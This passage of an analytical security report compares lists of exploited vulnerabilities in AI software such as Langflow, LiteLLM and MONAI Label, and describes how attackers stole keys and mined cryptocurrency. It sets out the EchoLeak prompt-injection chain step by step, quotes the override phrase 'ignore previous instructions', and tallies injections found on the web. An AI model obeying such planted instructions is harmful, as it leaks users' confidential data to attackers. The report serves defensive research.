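| VulnCheck | 37 |
| Wordfence | 20 |
| CISA | 19 |
| The other 73 sources | 228 |

The other 73 sources contributed about three flaws each, so the list depends heavily on organisations that report exploitation only occasionally. CISA was first for about 4% of the flaws, which is unsurprising because it mostly acts on other people's reports.

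VulnCheck keeps the list, is one of its sources and, as a CVE Numbering Authority, had issued the CVE records for 34 of the 495 flaws. For some of those 34, the same company may have detected the attack, named the flaw and declared it exploited. The evidence isn't necessarily wrong, but confirmation from a second organisation would be a better check.

### European lists

European authorities also keep lists, though much of the data comes from other databases. In *The Baby Steps of the European Union Vulnerability Database*, Ruohonen (2026) found 1,510 actively exploited vulnerabilities in the database run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The entries go back to about 2015, long before the database existed, because ENISA synchronises it with other databases. CISA's list had 1,488 entries in mid-January 2026, so nearly all of the European total could have come from there.

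Ruohonen also examined 1,291 vulnerabilities coordinated by ENISA or national response teams and found none among the exploited ones. He takes this as a sign that the European teams had not yet been active in assessing exploitation.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may change this by requiring manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities. Much like CISA, it defines these as vulnerabilities with reliable evidence that exploitation has already happened. It exempts flaws found through good-faith testing. But Ruohonen finds that it gives little guidance on how to determine that exploitation is active or whether an attack must reach a certain severity. Two manufacturers could therefore see the same failed attack on a decoy and reasonably disagree about whether they have to report it.

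GCVE's *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs* compares several lists. On 1 October 2026, it showed 2,812 entries from Previdian, 1,730 from CISA, 1,307 from Shadowserver, 62 from ENISA and the European response teams, and 28 from CIRCL, Luxembourg's response centre. Together, these lists contained 3,147 different vulnerabilities. The comparison did not include VulnCheck.

Agreement between lists is weaker evidence of exploitation than it appears. Half of the vulnerabilities on more than one list were added to all of their lists within a day of the first listing. GCVE warns that such close timing often results from one list copying another's dates. Only 31% of all the vulnerabilities had both first-hand observations, such as data from decoys, and reports from vendors, response teams or the public. Another 58% had only reports.

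### Twelve Langflow flaws

The Langflow flaws let us compare VulnCheck and CISA on a single AI product. The dates below come from a table Reiter and colleagues published in August 2026. For flaws CISA had not listed, the last column gives the time from VulnCheck's listing to CISA's catalogue of 27 August.

| Vulnerability | VulnCheck listed | CISA listed | Days behind VulnCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
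| CVE-2025-3248 | 12 April 2025 | 5 May 2025 | 23 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | 23 January 2026 | 21 May 2026 | 118 |
| CVE-2026-0770 | 14 February 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 157 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | 19 March 2026 | 25 March 2026 | 6 |
| CVE-2026-21445 | 9 April 2026 | Not listed | 140 so far |
| CVE-2026-5027 | 8 June 2026 | Not listed | 80 so far |
| CVE-2026-0769 | 24 June 2026 | Not listed | 64 so far |
| CVE-2026-55255 | 26 June 2026 | 7 July 2026 | 11 |
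| CVE-2024-37014 | 1 August 2026 | Not listed | 26 so far |
| CVE-2026-9198 | 4 August 2026 | 4 August 2026 | 0 |
| CVE-2026-55450 | 9 August 2026 | Not listed | 18 so far |
| CVE-2026-33497 | 11 August 2026 | Not listed | 16 so far |

Among the six flaws on both lists, the median lag was 17 days. This figure understates the typical lag because it leaves out the flaws that were still waiting to be listed. A Kaplan-Meier estimate, which includes the time those flaws had already waited, gives a median of 118 days. With only twelve flaws, one more listing could change that median a lot. The estimate also assumes that CISA will treat the waiting flaws like the others, but CISA may never list some of them.

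Severity does not explain which flaws CISA listed. Two of the six unlisted flaws have a CVSS score of 9.8, and the lowest score in the table, 8.4, belongs to a listed one.

The lags measure the time between the two organisations' decisions to list a flaw, so they don't show how long either took to act after the first attack. For CVE-2026-33017, Sysdig's decoys independently recorded an attack on 18 March. VulnCheck listed the flaw the next day, and CISA followed six days after that. The lag of zero for CVE-2026-9198 may mean that both organisations acted on the same report, or that VulnCheck added the flaw because CISA had.

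CVE-2026-33497, the latest addition, shows that two sensor networks can first detect attempts to exploit the same flaw at different times. The bug lets a stranger read files on a Langflow server, including the key that signs login tokens. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) dates the first attempt in its data to 19 August, eight days after VulnCheck listed the flaw, although CrowdSec had been running a detection rule since 3 August. By the end of the month, CrowdSec had recorded matching requests from 275 addresses.

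CrowdSec also checked CISA's catalogue of 27 August and found the same six Langflow flaws as in the table. A week later CISA added seven more flaws. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) names the gateway LiteLLM, the workflow tool Kestra, the web library Starlette and SonicWall's products among the affected products, but not Langflow. Starlette is a general-purpose library on which many AI servers depend, so the number of AI flaws in that batch depends on whether Starlette is counted as AI software.

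Attackers had meanwhile begun targeting vulnerabilities beyond the twelve. On 1 September, Arghire reported attacks on CVE-2026-0768, which is not in VulnCheck's table. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) described attempts to exploit a critical Langflow flaw in October.

### Caution or omission?

The gap between the lists is much wider outside Langflow. VulnCheck's decoys recorded exploitation of 61 of the 495 flaws it added to its list in the first half of 2026, and Garrity found only 12 of those 61 on CISA's list.

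Beardsley defends CISA by arguing that its catalogue was never meant to be complete. More than 100 federal agencies have to act on each entry, which makes every listed flaw "a million-dollar bug", and a mistaken entry would waste public money and damage CISA's reputation. Since VulnCheck's customers can ignore an entry they don't believe, CISA should arguably wait for better evidence than VulnCheck does. CISA also has little reason to list flaws in software that the government doesn't use. Many of the WordPress plugins on VulnCheck's list, for example, may be irrelevant to federal agencies.

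But this defence is weak for Langflow. CISA had already listed six Langflow flaws, so it evidently considered the product relevant. VulnCheck's decoys had recorded successful attacks through CVE-2026-5027 and CVE-2026-0769, which count as evidence under CISA's definition. A missing patch probably wasn't the obstacle either, because CISA tells agencies in its entry for an earlier Langflow flaw to stop using the product if they can't protect it. Both flaws were still missing from CISA's catalogue more than two months after VulnCheck listed them. The catalogue contains only the flaws CISA accepts, so it doesn't show why CISA left these out.

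A shortage of independent evidence cannot explain the whole gap either. VulnCheck was the first to report exploitation of only 37 flaws in the half-year, so another source must have been first for at least 24 of the 61 seen on its decoys. Even if those 24 included all 12 flaws on CISA's list, CISA had not listed at least 12 others with evidence from both VulnCheck's decoys and another source. Some may have been in products that don't matter to the government.

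Both explanations are probably true for different flaws. CISA's purpose explains much of the difference in length, but CISA also seems to have omitted some flaws that meet its own criteria. These omissions matter to federal agencies because an unlisted flaw doesn't trigger the shortest deadline. For researchers, CISA's list contains flaws with fairly reliable evidence of exploitation, but a flaw's absence from the list should not count as evidence that nobody has exploited it. VulnCheck's list is better for finding exploited AI flaws.

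### What an entry leaves out

CISA's entry for CVE-2025-3248, the first Langflow flaw it listed, is very short. Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) reproduces the main parts: the name "Langflow Missing Authentication Vulnerability", the listing date, a deadline of 26 May 2025 and an instruction to apply the vendor's mitigations or stop using the product. A full entry also has a description, a weakness type, a field for known use in ransomware campaigns and links.

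None of these fields gives the number of attacks or victims. Larkserve, the invented model server, had sixty real victims and fifty compromised decoys, but its entry would look the same if the attacker had reached only the decoys, or had tried once and failed.

The ransomware field is the only one about attackers, and as of January 2026 CISA had marked about 20% of its entries as known to be used in ransomware attacks. The rest could involve spies, people mining cryptocurrency or ransomware groups that nobody had reported. An entry's links don't necessarily lead to more information about the attackers. Beardsley reproduces an entry for the database MongoDB whose links lead to the vendor's bug tracker and the National Vulnerability Database.

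CISA's notices of new entries are also brief about the evidence. In a 1 June 2026 notice carried by Cal Poly's *US CERT Current Activity*, CISA gives "evidence of active exploitation" as its reason for adding a flaw in Oracle's WebLogic Server.

An entry also doesn't show whether attacks continue, since it records when CISA listed the flaw but not when anyone first or last exploited it. The intruder who mined cryptocurrency on VulnCheck's decoy used CVE-2025-3248 in April 2026, almost a year after CISA listed it. Attackers have probably stopped exploiting some other listed flaws. Beardsley compared the catalogue with EPSS, which predicts the chance of exploitation in the next 30 days, and found that about 24% of listed flaws scored below 10%. The ten lowest were all in Apple products, and attacks on iPhones tend to target people such as journalists and activists. These scores are predictions,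 and Beardsley suspects that listing a flaw raises its score, so attackers may have stopped exploiting more flaws than the scores suggest.

A listed flaw may not be enough on its own to let an attacker into a network. According to Beardsley, only 483 of the 1,488 flaws on the list in January 2026 let a remote attacker take control without a login or any action by a user. Attackers can use the others once they are inside the network, or by tricking someone into opening a page or file.

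CISA can also list a flaw as "exploited" without a criminal attack. *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that CISA listed a flaw in the Linux kernel and another in a JFrog product in August 2026 after OpenAI's agents had exploited them during an evaluation. CISA gave federal agencies three days to fix the Linux flaw (Security NEXT, *米当局、悪用カタログにLinux脆弱性など3件を追加*, 2026).

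GCVE has published a more detailed format for such lists, in which each claim of exploitation includes the name of the organisation making it and a level of confidence. Organisations can publish conflicting claims about the same flaw and don't have to reveal sensitive evidence. The format would let readers distinguish a confirmed break-in from a failed attempt on a decoy.

GCVE's comparison labels the evidence for all 1,730 of CISA's entries as "vendor report", although CISA also uses decoy data and government observations. The label looks like a default applied to the whole list. The comparison also gives "successful exploitation" as the strongest claim for 79% of all vulnerabilities and a confirmed compromise for 11%. CISA doesn't publish which of its entries rest on failed attempts, so nobody outside the agency can check how many of those successes were real.

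## How much exploitation of AI software has been found?

VulnCheck listed 495 vulnerabilities as newly exploited in the first half of 2026, including 28 in AI products. Reports from July to November bring the year's total for AI to at least 36. Most of the documented attacks used ordinary bugs in servers that anyone on the internet could reach, and the intruders usually wanted API keys or free computing power.

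### VulnCheck's 28 flaws

The 28 AI flaws are 5.7% of the total. Content management systems such as WordPress had 163, almost six times as many, followed by network edge devices such as firewalls and routers (68), operating systems (44) and server software (40), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

Garrity names 18 AI products or vendors with at least one newly exploited flaw. They include the workflow builders Langflow, Flowise, Dify and n8n, the gateway LiteLLM, the model server Ollama, the agent OpenClaw, and Ray and MLflow, which developers use when training models. VulnCheck listed seven Langflow flaws between January and June, a quarter of the total of 28. The other 17 names share the remaining 21 flaws, so at least 13 of them had only one each.

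Some products on the list are not obviously AI software. Budibase is a tool for building internal business applications, and Majordomo appears to be a home-automation system. n8n connects online services and can do so without an AI model. A stricter count would include 25 flaws or fewer.

VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on ten of the 28 flaws. For the other 18, the company relied on reports from other organisations, and Garrity does not say how many of these describe failed attempts, successful attacks on decoys or break-ins on real servers. The 28 are therefore flaws that somebody has tried to use, and probably fewer have produced victims.

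VulnCheck benefits commercially from a long list, but Garrity doesn't emphasize the AI figure. He calls AI products an emerging target and spends more of his report arguing that people have exaggerated the danger of flaws that AI discovers.

### Additions since June

At least eight more exploited AI flaws have become known since VulnCheck's count ended. Five are in Langflow: the four that VulnCheck listed in August, and CVE-2026-0768, which attackers were using by September. The other three are in Kestra (a workflow tool), GPUStack and MONAI Label, none of which are on Garrity's list.

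CISA also listed flaws in Ray, MLflow and LiteLLM in August and September. Garrity had already named these products, but not the individual flaws, so some or all of the three may be among his 28. The total for January to November is 36 to 39, plus any flaws missing from these sources.

GPUStack runs models across several machines with graphics processors. According to KIberblick's *GPUStack-Lücke macht Angreifer zum Admin* (2026), GPUStack by default treats any request from its own machine as coming from the administrator. If a web server on the same machine forwards outside requests, they all look local. An attacker can also fake a local address by adding a line to a request. Either way, an outsider gains administrator access and can create permanent API keys, read stored secrets and run code. The maintainers published an advisory on 31 July. Lee (2026) reports in *Weekly Security Brief*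 that CISA listed the flaw on 9 November and gave federal agencies three days to fix it.

The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) gives Amazon's account of an attack on MONAI Label, an open-source AI program for medical imaging. Over about 48 hours from 8 September, an attacker with suspected links to China directed AI agents at a list of addresses belonging to East Asian universities. On a server running MONAI Label, the agents found an unknown flaw that let them write files where they shouldn't, and exploited it in about 11 minutes. In a later session, they wrote a program into a file that Python loads whenever it starts, then launched a training job so that Python would run it, which gave them full control of the server. The attacker then directed the agents at machines running the same software in a second university's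 network.

Elsewhere, the agents tried to guess their way into a database at one university and a graphics-processor server at another, but failed.

CISA's catalogue gives a second, stricter count. Expel, a company that monitors other firms' systems for attacks, published a table of eleven AI flaws that CISA had listed by 19 August. One is in Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had inserted malicious code into. Trivy hardly counts as AI software, so excluding it and adding the later entries for LiteLLM, Kestra, GPUStack and MONAI Label brings the total at the end of November to 14.

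Even 14 may be too low, because 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker* also includes n8n and Marimo, a program for interactive Python notebooks. The tracker combines CISA's catalogue with some other confirmed cases, so CISA may not have listed n8n or Marimo.

### Exploited products by layer

The table lists the exploited flaws that have both an identifier and a dated source. It leaves out Flowise, n8n, Dify, Ollama and OpenClaw because Garrity names those products without saying which flaws attackers used. The earliest LiteLLM entry comes from Paganini (2026), in *BerriAI LiteLLM*. Several dates are the month CISA listed the flaw, so the first attacks may have come earlier.

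| Layer | Product and flaw | Type of flaw | First public evidence | Source | What attackers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow builder | Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 and eleven others | Several, including running code without a login | April 2025 | Reiter and colleagues | Collected credentials, mined cryptocurrency |
| Workflow builder | Kestra, CVE-2026-49869 | Login bypass that leads to running commands | August 2026 | Microsoft | Mined cryptocurrency, collected secrets |
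| Gateway | LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208 | SQL injection | April 2026 | Paganini | Sent their own commands to its database |
| Gateway | LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42271 | Command injection | June 2026 | Expel | Installed a miner on a decoy and probably stole keys from a real gateway |
| Gateway | LiteLLM, CVE-2026-59822 | Accepts false access tokens | August 2026 | Wiz | Asked which models were available |
| Model serving | GPUStack, CVE-2026-102895 | Treats outside requests as local | November 2026 | Lee | No details from CISA |
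| Training | Ray, CVE-2025-62593 | Not given in Expel's table | August 2026 | Expel | No details from CISA |
| Training | MLflow, CVE-2026-64849 | Not given in Expel's table | August 2026 | Expel | No details from CISA |
| Imaging application | MONAI Label, CVE-2026-133968 | Writing files outside the intended folder | Attack in September 2026, listed in November | The Hacker News | Took full control of a server |

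The flaw types in the table are less clear-cut than they appear. For example, Microsoft describes the Kestra flaw as an authentication bypass, while CISA lists it as command injection. Both descriptions fit because an attacker first gets past the login and then runs commands.

### Keys and computing power

Microsoft's three investigations are the best evidence of what intruders do on real AI servers. On a LiteLLM gateway, the attackers' program searched the running gateway's settings for anything that looked like a key, token or password, then tried up to three ways to send out what it found. The attackers used a stolen database password to copy LiteLLM's records of models and of the keys it had issued to its own users. They also prepared the machine for cryptocurrency mining and deleted rival miners' scheduled tasks.

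The second victim ran RAGFlow, which lets a model answer questions from an organisation's documents. The attackers altered RAGFlow's startup files so that it sent them a copy of each new API key a user entered. Microsoft found no miner there. Microsoft has only low confidence about which flaw let the attackers run code, so this break-in does not add to any count of exploited vulnerabilities.

On machines running Kestra, attackers installed a miner and read other programs' settings, which often contain passwords and cloud keys. They stored some of what they collected in Kestra's own database, which left fewer suspicious files behind.

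Wiz saw the same aims in attacks on its decoys. One LiteLLM function lets a user test a connection to an outside tool by entering the command that starts the tool. Attackers entered a command that downloaded a miner and then responded as a real tool would, so the test appeared to succeed. Others extracted the gateway's master key from memory. They also told the model to reply with only its name, which would show them whose model they had reached and whether it was worth stealing. On a Langflow decoy, an attacker hid a miner in a folder named after Anthropic's coding agent, where an administrator might overlook it.

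The attackers knew AI software well, but their aims were familiar. Intruders have long stolen passwords and mined cryptocurrency on other people's servers.

The MONAI Label attacker was trying to get further into university networks, rather than seeking keys or processors. Wiz also cites outside researchers who linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks on LiteLLM.

Mining may look more common than it is, because a miner keeps processors busy and constantly contacts outside servers. An intruder who copies one key and leaves is much harder to notice. Microsoft and Wiz also sell products that protect AI servers, so they presumably choose cases that show the need for them. Still, Microsoft said it didn't know how the RAGFlow attackers got in, which makes its other judgements more credible.

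### Exposed servers and ordinary bugs

Internet exposure is the most consistent feature of the documented cases. Microsoft thinks all three real victims it reported had exposed the software that the attackers entered through, and the MONAI Label attacker started from a list of IP addresses. Attacks on decoys aren't evidence for this pattern, because researchers expose decoys on purpose.

Many exploited flaws, but not all, involve a missing login check. Expel classes three of the six Langflow flaws in CISA's catalogue as pure authentication failures. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes another, CVE-2026-9198, that lets an attacker run code without logging in by combining several of Langflow's functions. But an attacker must log in to exploit CVE-2026-55255, which arose because Langflow checked that users had an account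 but not that they owned the workflow they asked to run. Exploiting CVE-2025-34291 requires a logged-in user to visit a malicious web page.

Attackers can also combine flaws to get around a login. Exploiting LiteLLM's command injection flaw, CVE-2026-42271, normally requires an account. Microsoft and Wiz describe how an attacker can bypass that requirement by using a second flaw, found in Starlette, the web library that LiteLLM uses. Microsoft thinks the attackers probably did this in the LiteLLM attack it describes.

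None of these attacks depends on how a language model responds to text. The same is true of at least 12 of the 14 AI flaws in CISA's catalogue. Expel's table lists no type for the other two, which are in Ray and MLflow. The 12 flaws could all occur in software unrelated to AI, and developers already know how to prevent most of them, for example by checking logins and keeping user input out of commands.

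The probable prompt injection on Wiz's decoys is the best candidate for an attack specific to language models. Wiz doesn't link it to a CVE identifier, so it isn't included in the count of exploited flaws. Its absence is weak evidence that prompt injection is rare, because the lists can include only attacks on flaws that somebody has named.

### Is AI software attacked more than its share?

AI products accounted for 5.7% of the newly exploited flaws in VulnCheck's list, while Girnus and colleagues found that AI accounted for 4.42% of the flaws disclosed in 2025. The gap is too small to show that attackers prefer AI software, and the two percentages measure different things.

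If 4.42% of the 495 exploited flaws had been in AI products, there would have been about 22, but VulnCheck found 28. If attackers had no preference for AI products, chance would still produce 28 or more about one time in nine. The real uncertainty is greater because once attackers and researchers start paying attention to a product, they tend to find several flaws in it. Without Langflow's seven flaws, AI's share would be 21 of 488, or 4.3%, slightly below 4.42%.

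The two sources differ even more in what they count as AI. About half of the AI records in the study by Girnus and colleagues concern graphics processors and other hardware, while Garrity's list of AI products includes no hardware. If half of the 2025 AI records also concerned hardware, AI software would account for only about 2.2% of disclosed flaws, and its share of exploited flaws would be more than two and a half times as large.

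That comparison may be unfair in the other direction. Garrity counts n8n as an AI product, and Expel tracks 161 CVE records for n8n alone, many of which a search for AI terms could miss. Other automation tools raise the same problem. Arghire (2026) reports in *Critical Node-RED Flaw Exploited in Attacks* that someone tried to install several malicious programs through a flaw in Node-RED. People use Node-RED to connect devices and online services, often without any AI, but Wiz includes it in its research on attacks against AI infrastructure.

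The periods also differ. For 148 of the 495 flaws (30%), the first evidence of exploitation came at least a year after the CVE record. Many of those records date from years when AI had a smaller share of disclosures, so 4.42% is too high a baseline for them. For the newest flaws, AI's share of 2026 disclosures would be a better baseline, and it could be higher or lower than the 2025 share.

Differences in detection alone could explain the gap. VulnCheck's decoys recorded ten of the exploited AI flaws, a larger proportion than they recorded of exploited flaws in general. In the extreme case that nobody would have known about those ten without the decoys, AI's share would fall to 18 of 485, or 3.7%. But specialist companies watch WordPress closely, which adds to the list of exploited flaws in non-AI software and makes AI's share look smaller.

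Attackers may well favour AI software, especially exposed workflow builders. To test this fairly, researchers would have to sort all the flaws published in one year into AI and other software under a single definition, then compare how many in each group attackers exploited within twelve months. They would also have to monitor both groups equally well for exploitation.

### Expel's 4.2%

Expel compared the publicity about AI attacks with the evidence. Its analysts were tracking more than 1,250 CVE records for 50 AI vendors and concluded that only 4.2% had evidence of exploitation. They think the headlines make the problem look considerably worse than it is.

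They may be right, but the 4.2% is not a usable rate of exploitation. Expel reports evidence of exploitation for 33 flaws, which is 2.6% of 1,250. The 4.2% roughly fits a total of 770, the number of records for the ten products Expel examined closely.

The number 33 is also doubtful. Expel counts exactly three exploited flaws in each of nine products and six in the tenth, Langflow, which adds up to 33. These are the same flaws it lists as the top three or top six to fix, so a product could have contributed three to the total whether it had a dozen exploited flaws or none.

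Expel can count flaws in a product that has not been exploited because it defines evidence of exploitation broadly. Its definition covers reports of attacks, demonstration code, and changes in EPSS scores, which are estimates of how likely a flaw is to be exploited. For one flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the table lists only a demonstration on GitHub. One of the three OpenClaw flaws has an EPSS score of only 2.4%.

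Demonstration code is particularly weak evidence of exploitation. VulnCheck's researchers review public exploits, and they most often reject a GitHub project because it contains no exploit code (Peterson, 2026, *Death By 20,000 PoCs*).

Expel's table of CISA listings gives a stricter estimate. Excluding Trivy, ten of roughly 1,250 flaws were in CISA's catalogue, or 0.8%. That is a minimum, since CISA had listed only half of the Langflow flaws that VulnCheck knew were exploited. An average over 50 vendors is also a poor guide to any one product. Expel tracks 121 Langflow flaws, and by mid-August VulnCheck had listed twelve Langflow flaws as exploited, or about one in ten.

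Expel concludes that attackers have exploited only a small minority of known AI flaws. It makes money partly by helping customers decide which security problems deserve attention, so the view that most flaws don't matter suits its business, but its conclusion broadly agrees with VulnCheck's data.

### CISA's September batch and the growth in listings

People who think the danger is growing quickly can point to the seven flaws CISA added to its catalogue on 2 September. Callahan (2026), in *Three-of-Seven CISA KEV Additions Now Target AI Infrastructure*, called this the first batch in which AI components made up nearly half of the additions.

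The three AI components in that count are LiteLLM, Starlette and JFrog Artifactory, a system for storing software packages. Callahan leaves out Kestra, although Microsoft had described it as an AI workload a week earlier. One could reasonably count one AI flaw in the batch (LiteLLM), two (with Kestra) or four (with Starlette and Artifactory as well). Callahan's article appeared on Forkast, a site that covers what it calls "the agentic economy" and so has an incentive to look for AI connections in the news.

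An earlier batch also included a flaw in AI software. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point Security Gateway Vulnerabilities* reports that in June CISA added two flaws together, one in LiteLLM and one in a Check Point security product. Half of that batch concerned AI, but percentages of such small groups mean very little.

Under CISA's September deadlines, federal agencies had three days to fix Kestra, Artifactory, Switchvox and SonicWall on the systems most at risk, but two weeks to fix LiteLLM and Starlette, according to eSecurity Planet. These deadlines don't suggest that CISA saw AI software as an unusual emergency. CISA didn't attribute the seven flaws to a single attacker or campaign.

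CISA added one of the 14 AI flaws to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue in 2025, four in the first half of 2026 and nine from July to November. Total additions to the catalogue grew much more slowly. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 in 2026 up to 27 November, 45% more than its figure of 224 for 2025. AI's share of additions therefore rose from about 0.4% in 2025 to about 4% in 2026.

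Talos, Cisco's security research group, also found a modest increase overall. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that additions to CISA's catalogue rose 37% in a year, while published flaws rose 105%. Talos used the figures to recommend Cisco products, but they roughly agree with KBY's count. Whichever figure is right, overall growth can't explain the rise in AI listings.

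Some of that rise comes from delays at CISA. VulnCheck had listed at least two of the nine AI flaws that CISA listed after June, both in Langflow, before July, including one in February, so not all nine listings reflect new attacks. The rise would also be smaller if the count missed earlier CISA listings. For example, one flaw each in n8n and Marimo before July would make the rise six to nine instead of four to nine.

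The evidence on how quickly attackers exploit flaws in AI software is mixed. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, recorded attempts to exploit a LiteLLM flaw within days of its disclosure on 10 April. Attackers exploited the MONAI Label flaw before its disclosure. CISA listed the GPUStack flaw more than three months after the advisory, but the listing doesn't show when the attacks began. Garrity found that attackers seemed to exploit flaws faster in security tools, developer tools, device management platforms and desktop applications than in other software, but did not include AI products in that group.

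The range of products has widened more clearly. At the end of June, all five AI flaws in the stricter count of CISA's catalogue were in Langflow or LiteLLM. Five months later, the count also included Ray, MLflow, Kestra, GPUStack and MONAI Label. MONAI Label is probably little known outside hospitals and medical research, and the agents that attacked it didn't need a published flaw to get in.

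## Which attacks on AI systems leave no vulnerability record?

Attackers can get into an AI system without a flaw that has an ordinary CVE record. They can find a server that requires no login, steal a key, publish a malicious package or plant text for an agent to read. They can also use a flaw that the software's maker disputes or that nobody else knows about. Counts of exploited vulnerabilities miss most of these attacks, although some had hundreds of victims.

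### Ray's disputed flaw

Anyone who can reach Ray's control panel, which has no login by default, can run a program on the whole cluster of machines. Security researchers reported this as a vulnerability in 2023, and it became CVE-2023-48022, with a CVSS score of 9.8.

Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, agreed to fix four other flaws reported at about the same time but rejected this one. It argued that Ray is meant to run users' code and that, according to the documentation, owners should keep Ray inside a strictly controlled network. The CVE record includes this objection and marks the flaw as disputed.

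In March 2024 the security firm Oligo reported that attackers had been exploiting the flaw since September 2023, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters. The intruders mined cryptocurrency and had access to database passwords, cloud credentials and keys for services such as OpenAI and Stripe. Oligo said many owners had no warning because some scanners ignore disputed vulnerabilities. In November 2025 Oligo described a second campaign, in which attackers used compromised clusters to find and infect others.

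Oligo sells software that monitors running programs for attacks, so it benefits from cases that scanners miss. But Anyscale never denied that Ray behaves this way. Anyscale was also right that a firewall would have kept the attackers out. Many owners had none, though, and attackers were still finding their systems two years later. Leaving disputed records out of a count is a reasonable way to remove doubtful ones, but it also leaves out one of the best-documented series of attacks on AI software.

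### Open servers and resold access

Anyone who finds a model server with no login can use it. In January 2026, the firm Pillar Security described a group that scanned for open servers, tested which models they offered and sold discounted access through a website. Pillar's decoys recorded about 35,000 attack sessions in a few weeks, but that count doesn't show how many real servers the group resold access to.

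Other thieves steal keys to paid models, a practice Sysdig named "LLMjacking" in May 2024. In the case it described, attackers took cloud credentials from a system running an outdated version of Laravel, a framework for building websites. They tested the credentials by sending the cloud provider deliberately invalid requests. An error about the request's format, rather than a refusal of access, showed that the account could use the model. The tests ran up no charges that might alert the owner.

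The thieves also used a program that forwards other people's requests to the model, which would let them sell access without showing buyers the stolen credentials. Sysdig calculated that using such an account to its limits could cost the owner more than $46,000 a day, though no victim is known to have been billed that much.

This theft did involve a known vulnerability, but it was in Laravel. A search for exploited AI vulnerabilities would miss it, even though the thieves wanted to use AI models and the owner would have received the bill.

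Often nobody knows how a key was stolen. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used its customers' keys to reach OpenAI's image model on Microsoft's cloud. The group sold access along with tools for making images that Microsoft prohibits. Microsoft told the court that it didn't know exactly how the group had obtained all the keys. Some may have been stolen through exploited software, and developers may have accidentally published others in their code.

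More recently, Amazon has seen attackers use Artex, a hacking tool that runs on language models, to steal credentials for AI models, according to *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026).

### Malicious packages and OpenClaw skills

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers download packages. These versions searched a machine for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. One version ran whenever Python started, even if the owner never opened LiteLLM. LiteLLM's developers used the security scanner Trivy in their automated builds. The attackers had compromised Trivy a few days earlier and obtained LiteLLM's publishing credentials through it.

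PyPI removed the packages within hours. Careful patching would not have protected the victims, and updating promptly would have increased their risk because the newest version was malicious.

Trivy's compromise has a CVE record and is listed in CISA's catalogue. The exploited LiteLLM flaws with dated public evidence are all programming mistakes, so a list of them leaves out the malicious packages. Because the rules make a CVE record optional for tampered software, one attack in a chain can have a record while another in the same chain has none.

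OpenClaw has a similar problem with skills, which are add-ons that let the agent do new tasks. A skill consists mainly of written instructions, which OpenClaw loads when a session starts and treats as equal in authority to the owner's. In February 2026 the firm Koi Security examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub, the public site for sharing them, and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 to a single campaign. Many included instructions for the user to install a supposedly necessary program that stole passwords.

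About 12% of the skills were malicious, but that doesn't mean 12% of users installed one. One campaign had uploaded nearly all the malicious ones, and people may mostly install a few popular skills.

Suwansathit and colleagues describe a malicious skill that used the model to fetch and run a program in two stages, without passing through the part of OpenClaw that checks commands. The skill would still have worked if the developers had fixed every weakness described in the 77 advisories about that component. Only 28 of the 470 OpenClaw advisories concern the distribution of plugins and skills. Those advisories describe weaknesses in OpenClaw, and a new malicious skill doesn't necessarily reveal a new weakness, so the number of advisories is a poor measure of how many malicious skills exist.

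### EchoLeak, a record without known victims

Some prompt injections do get CVE records. The best known is EchoLeak, or CVE-2025-32711, which researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. The attack worked like this:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. The wording seems to address a human reader, which helps the email get past Microsoft's filter for prompt injection.
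2. The employee later asks Copilot a question. Copilot searches for relevant material and retrieves the email together with confidential files.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and adds an image to its answer. The image's web address contains some of the confidential information.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the information to the attacker.

Attackers could exploit a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot without an employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, published the vulnerability record in June 2025 and said no customers had been affected. Because Microsoft runs Copilot, it is better placed than anyone to check, but outsiders can't see its logs.

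EchoLeak would count as one AI vulnerability with a critical severity score and no known exploitation. An injection that attackers use but that has no vulnerability record is much harder to find. Several groups have looked for these by searching the web for text aimed at AI systems.

### Prompt injections on the open web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) give the most detailed numbers in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Many matches came from pages that only discuss prompt injection, so the researchers reviewed the 27,860 matches individually or in groups of similar cases and found that 12,075 were real instructions to AI systems.

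Those instructions appeared on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000, and on only 285 websites. The team found another 3,312 through Censys and Shodan, which are search engines for internet-connected machines, for a total of 15,387. They sorted the instructions by purpose, and some had more than one:

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting an AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
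| Protecting personal information or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Revealing that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, website or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

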